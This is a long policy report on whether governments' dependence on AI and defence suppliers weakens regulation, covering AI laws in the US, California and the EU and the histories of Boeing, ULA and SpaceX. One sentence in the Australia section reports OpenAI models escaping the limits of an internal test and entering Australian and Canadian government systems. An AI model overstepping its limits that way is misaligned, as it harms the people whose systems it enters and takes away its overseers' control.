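The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was meanwhile investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. So the government was willing to investigate several of its suppliers at once. But an inquiry doesn't interrupt anyone's service, and the FTC has no law on frontier AI safety to enforce.

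The US federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the idea to return because the administration had endorsed a narrower version and large technology companies still wanted it. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, proposed in 2026, would override state laws for three years, down from ten in an earlier version.

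Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, thinks even three years is too long. He argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent bodies have independent ideas and notice problems that a single regulator would miss. Dependence is another reason to keep state laws, because the federal government relies on the models for war and intelligence and the states don't. If Congress overrode the states without writing strict rules of its own, it would leave regulation to the federal government, which has the most to lose from enforcing it.

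Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the political scientist Steven Cohen, who expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto whatever they pass. Another academic, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans might cooperate because they have seen the results of doing nothing. For now, the AI measures with a chance of becoming law in 2026 are three export bills that lawmakers may add to a defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three bills, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. None of the bills would limit what an American developer may build.

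### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will soon require developers to hire independent auditors, and under SB 813 California will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The SB 813 arrangement resembles the private certification that Ball proposed.

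None of these laws lets a state block a dangerous model, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. In February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

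California's fear of losing the AI industry explains its mild rules better than its own use of the models does. States do use them, and Anthropic's founders listed child services among the work that government customers do with Claude, but a state has little reason to fear losing its software because it requires developers to publish a document. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, and the argument was mostly about innovation and investment. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. This looks like Lindblom's structural power, and it could have happened even if state offices didn't use AI.

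### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, try to make them fail under attack, secure them and report serious incidents (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $138 million based on 2025 sales and more than $1 billion based on 2026 sales.

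The Commission started with requests for information, the mildest of these powers. These requests are stronger than an American invitation to share a model because the Commission can fine a company that gives false answers. But they don't put any government's access to a model at risk. Only an order to withdraw a model that European governments use would test whether dependence holds the Commission back.

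The AI Act already causes some problems for Europe. The gap in releases between Britain and the EU was small, but Europeans complain about waiting for new models, and American companies and politicians oppose the Act. Most leading developers nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

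The Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The prediction that governments exempt their own use therefore fits a place with strict rules as well as Washington. The exemption has a limited effect on the Act, because a developer that also sells its model to the public still has duties for that model.

Europe's own politics also suggest that it is easier for a government to be strict with AI firms when their jobs and tax revenue are abroad. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most capable models. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The binding rules survived, and they now fall mostly on American companies.

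### Australia after the Medicare incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had got around the limits of an internal test entered Australian and Canadian government systems, Tom's Hardware reports. The Australian system was a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australia had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but in December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

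The government made fairly light use of OpenAI's models. More than 7,000 officials had taken part in a 2024 trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant built on those models, but they could return to older software without much harm. The government could therefore restrict OpenAI's products with little disruption. If it kept buying them unchanged, trust in the company's repairs or a wish for investment would explain that better than the difficulty of switching. Its decision to rely on existing laws came before the break-in, so it can't show that the government was protecting a supplier it had reason to punish.

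### Who checks the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, a weakness it shares with Britain's institute. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government after the June shutdown should improve the tests, but they also make CAISI depend on a company it tests.

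A law that made testing mandatory might not solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement for assessment before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute notes that with roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by a new industry of private assessors.

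How well private checks on AI firms work depends on who hires the checkers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency. Safety measurements have a similar problem. OpenAI wants to base safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the figures it published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

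Some regulators also use the models in their oversight work. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on Claude that can summarise reports of side effects and help choose which sites to inspect. The agency doesn't regulate Anthropic, although it approves medical devices that contain AI. The FTC is a closer case because it might investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose government-wide offers of ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar were open to it.

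Officials learn about a product's faults by using it, and few would drop a case to keep a drafting assistant. It would be worse if an investigator used a company's model to summarize that company's documents, because the summary might leave something out without anyone noticing. An agency could avoid this cheaply by using a rival's model or an open-weight one in those investigations.

### Why a supplier might ask for rules

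On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for five rules. Developers would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test each model, and the government could block its release or training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could slow the industry down if models' abilities grew faster than safeguards. The Decoder reported that Amodei had also asked for mandatory testing and a power to block models in June, using aviation safety as his example.

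Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay hours later. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof from developers that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes these as principles for shared industry standards. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the principles or what governments would do, so they asked for much less than Amodei did. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

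Critics think such companies want protection from their rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Last August he compared its plan for pre-release testing to queuing at a driving-licence office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in his favour. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to remain one of a few dominant firms unless its revenue keeps growing very fast.

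The economic argument is sound in principle. If testing cost a developer $100 million a year, that would be 0.3 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. A rule that covered open-weight models could hurt rivals even more. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that these models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, told Tom's Hardware that the timing was "very suspicious" but that the companies' safety worries were also real.

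How much protection a rule gives depends on its details. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would be exempt from them. Amodei's proposed waiting period and speed limit would hold back the leaders and give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic has itself delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants states to be free to go beyond the federal minimum, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

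But a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers was weaker than what the company asked for in public. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, let companies pay their own evaluators, and set such a high bar for blocking a model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. Brockman, who now wants limits on superintelligence, helped finance a political fund whose first target in 2025 was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

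These calls complicate the claim that suppliers use the government's dependence on them to avoid rules. In Washington, one of the government's most important suppliers is asking for binding rules, and the government is refusing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose company matters less to the Pentagon, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Dependence could still make officials reluctant to regulate, because a defence department may want new models quickly even if their developer would accept a delay. Badly designed rules could increase that dependence if they drove out smaller rivals and left the government with fewer companies to buy from. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who warns against a "safety cartel", wants competition rules and requirements that AI systems work with one another, which would also reduce lock-in for governments.

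### Other explanations

At least four other explanations fit the light federal rules as well as dependence does:

- Ideology. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Federal agencies' listed uses of AI had roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the stricter policy was in force, so a change of president explains the loosening better than a rise in use.
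- Rivalry with China. Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. The rivalry also explains why export controls have broader support than rules for American developers.
- Lobbying. Technology companies have opposed many state and federal rules. But Anthropic and Meta want different things, so their lobbying can't fully explain which side the White House takes.
- Location. The companies are American, and Washington would bear more of the economic cost of slowing them than Brussels would. France's behaviour in 2023 supports this explanation, although California was the first state to pass a frontier law.

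Comparing four jurisdictions isn't enough to separate the effects of five causes, especially when the heaviest user of AI is also the companies' home, is China's main rival and has the most hostile president. Comparing the same government at different times helps a little. The Biden order shows that a government can tighten its rules while its use of AI grows, but agencies then mostly used AI for lighter work, and few would have noticed losing access to a model.

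The new Congress will face the same companies, rivalry and military use as the old one. If it passes binding rules and Trump vetoes them, ideology will look more important than dependence. If Democrats write strict rules for the public market but exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, dependence will look more important, though only for the government's own use.

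## Defence contractors and rocket launches

The American government relied on a few companies for weapons and rockets long before it bought AI models. It is often their main customer, and sometimes their only one, so the companies need the government as much as it needs them. AI developers, by contrast, earn nearly all their money from other customers. SpaceX, the rocket company founded by Elon Musk, survived its early years on government contracts but now makes most of its money from other customers too.

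### From 51 contractors to 5

The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires the other firms on a project. The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The original 51 did not all compete for the same work, so the department's figures for each type of product are more useful. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, and the number making surface ships fell from 8 to 2. The number making expendable launch vehicles, the rockets that put satellites into orbit, fell from 6 to 2.

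The Pentagon had encouraged defence contractors to merge. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) quotes a Washington Post account of a 1993 dinner that the industry later called "the last supper". William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told executives that budget cuts would endanger at least half the firms making combat jets, missiles and satellites, and urged them to combine. The Pentagon preferred a few healthy suppliers to many failing ones.

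The Pentagon still had some control over which firms merged. It assesses each proposed merger and advises the antitrust authorities, who decide whether to allow it. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, stopped Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman. But by then both companies were themselves the products of earlier mergers.

### Suspension, debarment and waivers

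When a contractor cheats, the government can sue it, prosecute it, or stop buying from it. An agency can suspend a firm for a limited time during an investigation or court case, and can debar it, usually for up to three years, after concluding that it did wrong. Both apply across the federal government, so a firm that the Air Force suspends can't normally win new work from NASA. The rules treat exclusion as a way to protect the government rather than punish the firm, so a contractor can avoid it by showing that it has removed the people responsible and tightened its controls.

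Several features make these penalties lighter for a large supplier. An agency can suspend one division and keep buying from the rest of the company. Existing contracts usually continue. The head of an agency can also waive the exclusion for a "compelling reason". Examples in the Pentagon's rules include an urgent need and a product that only this contractor can supply, so the waiver favours the firms the government depends on most.

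*Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists violations and alleged violations since 1990 by the 43 largest contractors of fiscal year 1999, which received more than 45 percent of federal contract money. Only one of them, General Electric, had been excluded from federal contracting in that time, and only for a few days. The number of violations is hard to interpret because large companies have more contracts and so more chances to break a rule. But if the government had applied the rules equally, one would expect more than one brief exclusion among so many firms.

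### Three studies of how government treats its contractors

*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) used share prices to compare penalties at large and small contractors. When the press reports that a firm is under investigation, its share price moves partly with the market and partly because of the news. The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return expected from the market's movement. If the market rises 1 percent in a day and a share that normally follows it falls 2 percent, the abnormal return is about −3 percent.

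Companies' shares fell abnormally on reports that they had been investigated, indicted or suspended for military procurement fraud. The falls were significantly smaller for the top 100 defence contractors than for unranked firms, even allowing for company size. Investors apparently expected the government to go easier on its main suppliers. They may also have learned less from each report if they already knew that auditors were always examining the big contractors. High-ranked contractors tend to have political influence as well as being hard to replace, so the result doesn't show which of the two protected them.

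The study also concerns fraud against the government as a buyer. The harshest administrative penalty for such fraud is to stop buying from the firm, which hurts the government too. A safety regulator can often fine a firm without interrupting deliveries, so leniency over fraud doesn't necessarily mean leniency over safety.

Mills, Nutter and Schwab (2013), in *The Effect of Political Sensitivity and Bargaining Power on Taxes*, studied a different part of government, the tax authority. They measured political sensitivity by combining how visible a firm's federal contracts make it with how much the firm relies on them. Politically sensitive contractors paid more federal tax than similar firms, but the difference was smaller when they had more bargaining power over the government. *Tax Monitoring as a Political Cost* gives the usual explanation for the higher tax, which is that firms in the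 public eye expect more scrutiny and so avoid aggressive behaviour.

Selling to the government can therefore make a firm more careful, especially if it needs the contracts. The effect is weaker when the firm has bargaining power. The tax authority does not buy weapons, so the findings suggest that when one part of government depends on a firm, this can affect how other parts treat it. But the study compares firms that differ in many ways, and the lower taxes could come from the companies' own tax planning rather than from lenient officials. Paying tax is also unlike delaying a dangerous product, so the findings may not apply to AI regulation.

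Carril and Duggan had the most data. They used 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from fiscal years 1985 to 2001, which they sorted into 97 markets such as aircraft, guided missiles and maintenance. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. Then they estimated

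Y = a + t + (β × HHI) + error

where Y is an outcome such as the share of money awarded without competition, a is the usual level in that market, t is the general level in that year, and β is the effect of concentration.

A market can also become concentrated because one firm is better, which would distort the estimate. So they used only the change in concentration that four large mergers would have caused by themselves, given the firms' earlier shares. When firms with shares s₁ and s₂ merge, the index rises by (s₁ + s₂)² − s₁² − s₂², or 2s₁s₂. For two firms with 10 percent each, the rise is 0.02. A merger of that size increased the share of money going to contracts with one bidder or no competition by 7 percentage points. It increased the share going to cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a firm's costs and adds a fee, by 5 points. The same test on the merger that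 the Justice Department had stopped supported their interpretation.

Costs did not rise noticeably. Spending in the markets that became more concentrated fell relative to spending in the others, and large weapons programmes run by merged firms did not become more expensive than those run by other firms. Toh and Mullins, who trace the Pentagon's present reliance on AI firms back to these years, complain that consolidation failed to make weapons cheaper, which is consistent with this result. The data don't record how many items the Pentagon bought, so the main analysis couldn't measure price per item directly.

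Carril and Duggan's study shows that a government can lose competition among its suppliers and still control what it pays. They infer that the government's power as a buyer kept prices down, since a firm that overcharges its only customer must deal with that customer again the next year. This is encouraging about contractors but of little help with AI, because an AI developer doesn't need the Pentagon's next order. The study doesn't directly address safety rules.

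### The Air Force suspends Boeing

In 1998 the Air Force divided its satellite launches between two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. Boeing got 19 launches and Lockheed got 9. Investigators later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition.

On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that worked on launches. It moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed, and let Lockheed prepare a launch pad in California, where only Boeing's new rocket had been due to fly. The Air Force could impose such a heavy penalty on one of the country's two main launch companies because Lockheed had already flown a rocket of the same class.

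Lockheed couldn't replace Boeing everywhere. GPS satellites flew on Boeing's older Delta II rocket, and the Air Force waived the suspension to keep buying launches it needed. The suspension covered only Boeing's launch units, so its much larger aircraft and missile business continued. The Air Force ended the suspension in March 2005, after more than nineteen months, when Boeing accepted stricter ethics controls. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and another in which it had hired an Air Force official who had negotiated with the company while arranging a job there.

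So the government punished Boeing where it had another supplier and granted exceptions where it had none. But Boeing had broken a rule that protects fair bidding, and the Air Force was itself a victim, so officials had more reason to act than they would over a safety breach that harmed only the public.

### A monopoly the Pentagon wanted

Two months after the suspension ended, Boeing and Lockheed proposed to combine their government launch businesses. Both had expected many commercial satellite launches that never came, and were losing money on their new rockets. The FTC, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, concluded that the joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA), would have a monopoly on medium and heavy launches for the government and would reduce competition on price and quality.

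The FTC still allowed the joint venture in October 2006, because the Defense Department said the benefits to national security outweighed the harm. The department argued that a single team launching more often would be more reliable than two teams with too little work, and that keeping both rockets would leave a spare if one failed. The FTC required ULA to treat all satellite makers equally and keep their confidential information from its parent companies, and the Defense Department would appoint an official to check that it complied.

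The regulator correctly identified the harm and described it in public, but gave way because the customer that would bear much of that harm asked it to. As with the European Central Bank and the tax on repos, one part of government defended an industry it worked through against another part's policy. The Pentagon may well have been right about reliability, and ULA's rockets went on to have an excellent record. But it had reduced its suppliers from two to one, three years after it had needed one of them in order to punish the other.

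SpaceX had sued to stop the merger. A court dismissed the case because the company had no rocket that could yet compete.

### How SpaceX ended that dependence

By 2008 SpaceX had almost no money left, after three failed launches of its first rocket. Days before Christmas, NASA gave it a large contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Musk told CBS that he blurted out "I love you guys!" over the phone, according to WXXI News' *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust* (2026). Lori Garver, NASA's deputy administrator under President Obama, explained in KIOS's *How the U.S. became highly reliant on Elon Musk* (2025) that the agency's policy was to try to give several companies contracts for the same mission, so that it wouldn't rely on one.

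The Air Force was slower. In 2013 it ordered 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition, and SpaceX sued the following year. They settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. In May it certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 to carry military satellites. ULA did not bid for the first competitive launch, and SpaceX won it in 2016 for $82.7 million, about 40 percent below what the Air Force had expected to pay.

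SpaceX also reduced US dependence on Russia. ULA's Atlas V used Russian engines, which Congress began to restrict after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2020, SpaceX's Dragon capsule started carrying astronauts. NASA had relied on Russian spacecraft since the last space shuttle flew in 2011, paying up to $80 million a seat and about $4 billion in all, according to *A Plan B for space?* (Ben-Itzhak, 2026).

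Much of SpaceX's advantage came from landing and reusing the first stage of its rocket, which made launches cheaper and more frequent. By August 2020, SpaceX and ULA shared the military's main launch contracts, which covered more than 30 heavy launches planned for fiscal years 2022 to 2027 (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). ULA had the larger share, and the military again had two strong suppliers. The Pentagon's 2022 list of companies making expendable launch vehicles still named only Boeing and Lockheed, perhaps because SpaceX's Falcon 9 is partly reusable. Boeing and Lockheed owned ULA together, so the list counted one launch company as two and left out SpaceX, its only real rival.

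| Period | Who could launch large American military satellites |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Boeing and Lockheed Martin |
| 2006–2015 | ULA alone |
| 2015–2024 | ULA and SpaceX |
| Autumn 2026 | Mostly SpaceX, while rivals deal with failures |

### The threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

President Trump and Musk fell out in public in June 2025, days after Musk left his post as a government adviser. Trump threatened to end SpaceX's federal contracts. Musk posted in response that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, then the only American spacecraft taking people to the space station. He later deleted the message.

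White House officials then reviewed the contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel the military ones, according to *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The obstacle was practical rather than legal, because the government can generally end a contract it no longer wants if it pays the firm's costs. By the earlier formula, the government would have lost more by leaving than the president could gain, so his threat wasn't credible.

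The dispute between Trump and Musk is the clearest evidence in the launch market that dependence reduces a government's bargaining power, but it is poor evidence about regulation, because Trump had no rule to enforce. He was angry with a critic, and most people would be glad that a president couldn't cancel contracts for that reason. Musk's threat to withdraw didn't last either, probably because NASA was then still an important customer and a sudden exit would have alarmed all his other customers.

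The government kept buying from SpaceX, which has won at least $10 billion in new federal contracts since Musk left his advisory post, according to a count by the left-leaning Democracy Defenders Fund cited in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026). These include about $2.3 billion for a military communications network and $4.2 billion for satellites that track aircraft and missiles. The official request for the tracking satellites closely matched what SpaceX could already offer, people familiar with it told the Journal. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, told senators that some programmes couldn't wait for more companies to take part.

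Musk and Trump had also reconciled by then, so friendship may explain some of the contracts. SpaceX's performance may explain some too, since Garver says the company repeatedly did more for less money, and sooner.

### A supplier that no longer needs the customer

SpaceX plans to retire the Falcon 9, the rocket the government depends on. It wants to move its engineers and factories to Starship, a much larger rocket that can carry its newest satellites and, Musk hopes, data centres into space. By July 2026 it was turning away customers who wanted a Falcon 9 to themselves after 2028, although it would probably keep flying the rocket for the Pentagon and NASA, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX is turning away Falcon customers in major bet on Starship*.

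Three months later the Pentagon's position looked worse. The Space Force, which buys launches for the military, tried to book three missions, but SpaceX declined them and no other company offered, according to a Politico report summarised by Boggioni (2026) in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*. Many military satellites don't fit Starship. ULA's new Vulcan rocket had been grounded for part of the year after booster problems, and a New Glenn rocket from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin had exploded in May on the company's only Florida launchpad. A senior Space Force official played down the concern.

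NASA has a similar problem. In September it bought three more Dragon flights for $946 million, enough to last through 2028 if it uses one every six months, but the space station is due to operate until 2030. That is about $315 million a flight, up about a tenth in four years from the roughly $287 million each that NASA paid for five flights in 2022, much as one would expect from inflation. SpaceX doesn't seem to be using its position to overcharge. It just has better uses for its engineers, since NASA is almost the only customer for flights that carry people.

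Klein and colleagues described hold-up as a supplier demanding more money because the customer is stuck. Their theory doesn't quite cover the risk that a supplier will stop making a product because the customer has become unimportant. AI developers likewise retire older models when new ones sell better, and an agency that has certified one version and built software around it may not want to move at the developer's pace.

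SpaceX's sources of revenue explain the change. In the first nine months of 2026, it made about $2.1 billion from launches, $12.8 billion from its satellite internet service Starlink and $10.9 billion from AI, WXXI News reports. The US government is still its largest single customer and provided about $4 billion of revenue in 2025. But even if that rate had doubled this year, it would be less than a quarter of the three businesses' revenue. When Democrats promised to investigate Musk's contracts after November's elections, he wrote that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want".

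Officials are trying to restore competition among launch companies. In July, the Space Force allowed two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, to bid for launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*). The Pentagon has offered the rocket company Rocket Lab a conditional loan of $150 million, and a bill in Congress would make NASA use at least two companies for lunar landers. None of these measures will quickly provide a large rocket. SpaceX carried out nearly 94 percent of American orbital launches in 2025 and about 90 percent so far in 2026. Those figures exaggerate the government's dependence, because many of the launches carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites.

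### Safety rules for launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches to protect the public on the ground and in aircraft. It has repeatedly stopped SpaceX from flying. After the first full Starship exploded in April 2023, the FAA listed 63 corrections and didn't license another flight until November. It grounded Falcon 9 in July 2024 after an engine failure in orbit. In September 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009, alleging that SpaceX had used an unapproved control room and fuel depot in 2023, and Musk threatened to sue.

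By then the military and NASA already relied heavily on SpaceX, so dependence didn't prevent enforcement. But the fine was tiny for a company of this size, and Falcon 9 was flying again after about two weeks, while the investigation of the failure was still open. The FAA judged that the fault had not endangered the public. The rocket's long record of success is a simpler explanation for the quick return than pressure to resume flights, which the agency's critics could suspect.

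Unlike the FAA, the Air Force buys rockets, and it also owns launch sites. In November 2025 SpaceX got permission to fly Starship up to 76 times a year from a military-owned pad near Cape Canaveral, almost three times the maximum Space Force officials had envisaged in a 2022 memo. ULA warned that this would disrupt other companies' launches. According to the Journal, the military justified the higher number in documents partly on the grounds that it would give the Air Force access to Starship. The Air Force therefore helped to set the flight limit for a rocket it wanted to use.

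Trump has also made launch licensing easier for the whole industry. In August 2025 he ordered the transport department, which includes the FAA, to speed up or remove environmental reviews. SpaceX gains most because it launches most, but the order also fits Trump's support for deregulation and his wish to stay ahead of China in space.

### Rockets, satellites and AI from one firm

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June. One company now launches the government's satellites, carries much of the government's communications and sells it a frontier model.

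Grok is easier to replace than SpaceX's rockets or satellites, because OpenAI, Google and others sell rival models. But if the government quarrelled with SpaceX over Grok, officials would have to consider the rockets and satellites too, even if SpaceX made no threat. A penalty against Grok might therefore seem riskier now than when xAI was a separate company.

The merger also gives the government more ways to put pressure on the company. An AI developer needs few official permissions, but SpaceX can't operate Starship and Starlink without launch licences from the FAA and radio frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission. If Washington were willing to use those powers, it could find it easier to make SpaceX accept a rule on AI than to make Anthropic accept one. Using a rocket licence to settle a dispute about AI would probably end in court.

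In January 2026, shortly before the merger, users made Grok produce sexual images of real people without their consent. California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations within weeks. In the same month, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's Texas launch site that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon, which wanted the model, showed less concern about its safeguards than the authorities that didn't buy it, although the Pentagon's users weren't the people at risk and its copy would work under different conditions.

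### The speed limit on Starshield

SpaceX provides Starshield, a military version of Starlink, to the US government, which lets Ukraine use it. In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that it no longer worked at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour, so interceptor drones chasing fast Russian drones lost their connection. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October, while the restrictions lasted.

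Nobody accepted responsibility for the limit. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president made such decisions. Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits itself under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the decision rested with the company. Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", according to International Business Times UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). Other reports said Musk had suggested the limit to Trump. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump told Musk on 21 October to lift the limit and was frustrated two days later that it was still in place. Service returned by 24 October, but Ukraine reported new disruptions on 12 November.

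According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), either a contractor made a life-and-death decision alone or the president restricted an ally's communications. Only the first would show a supplier using its power over the government. In the second case, the government would have used its supplier against Ukraine and let the company take some of the blame.

A commercial motive is possible too. The Washington Post reported on 28 November that Musk had learned the US military was flying one-way drones with Starshield on a cheaper plan meant for use on the ground. A speed limit would prevent that. But SpaceX called the story, which was mainly about Iran, "patently false", and the Pentagon disputed parts of it, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX rejects report that Iran used Starlink*.

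If SpaceX did act alone, the Pentagon has treated it very differently from Anthropic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because it feared the company might alter Claude during an operation. Someone did change the Starshield service during a war, but as far as is publicly known, the Pentagon hasn't considered a similar designation for SpaceX. It has no replacement for Starshield, while it had several for Claude, so the difference in treatment is what one would expect if dependence protects a supplier. Musk's closeness to the president would also explain it, as would an order from the White House.

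Oversight has been slow. When nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general, an independent auditor, to investigate, the office referred them to the Air Force. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who will probably become its chairman in January, wrote to Musk that SpaceX had given his staff no substantive response. He said the episode put all of the company's government contracts in question.

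His main threat is to withhold money for government-owned satellite systems that SpaceX is developing until the company meets certain conditions, according to CNN's account in Focus.ua's *Мільярдні контракти SpaceX під загрозою* (2026). This is more credible than Trump's 2025 threat, because Congress would be delaying future systems rather than switching off ones that soldiers already use. But it could backfire, because systems the government owned and controlled would make it less dependent on SpaceX's goodwill, and delaying them would keep the military on the company's commercial network for longer.

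### Which kind of supplier an AI firm resembles

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic resemble SpaceX in 2026 more than Boeing in 2003, because they don't depend on government contracts to survive. They can refuse government work, as SpaceX did when it declined the three military missions.

But the AI firms are much easier to replace than SpaceX. After ULA was created in 2006, it took nine years, a lawsuit and large NASA contracts before the military could use a second launch company. Replacing Claude in most AI workflows took about four months, by the Pentagon's count. A new rocket needs factories, launchpads and years of test flights, and a satellite may fit only one kind of rocket. Most text prompts will run on any model, even if the answers get worse.

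That difference should make governments freer to penalise an AI developer than a launch company, as long as they keep several developers in use. In 2003 the Air Force could move seven launches away from Boeing because it had paid to keep two rockets flying. It later decided that keeping two companies cost too much, and when it wanted a second one again, it had to wait for a newcomer to build a rocket.

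## Cloud computing: Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers governments cannot easily leave

Governments have more cloud companies to choose from than rocket companies, but they seldom leave the one they first picked. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software in someone else's data centres. The largest sellers are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. About 95 percent of British public bodies depend on the big American cloud firms, according to The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026). In cloud computing, unlike in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the authorities often had a rule to enforce against a supplier their own government needed.

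### Why cloud customers stay

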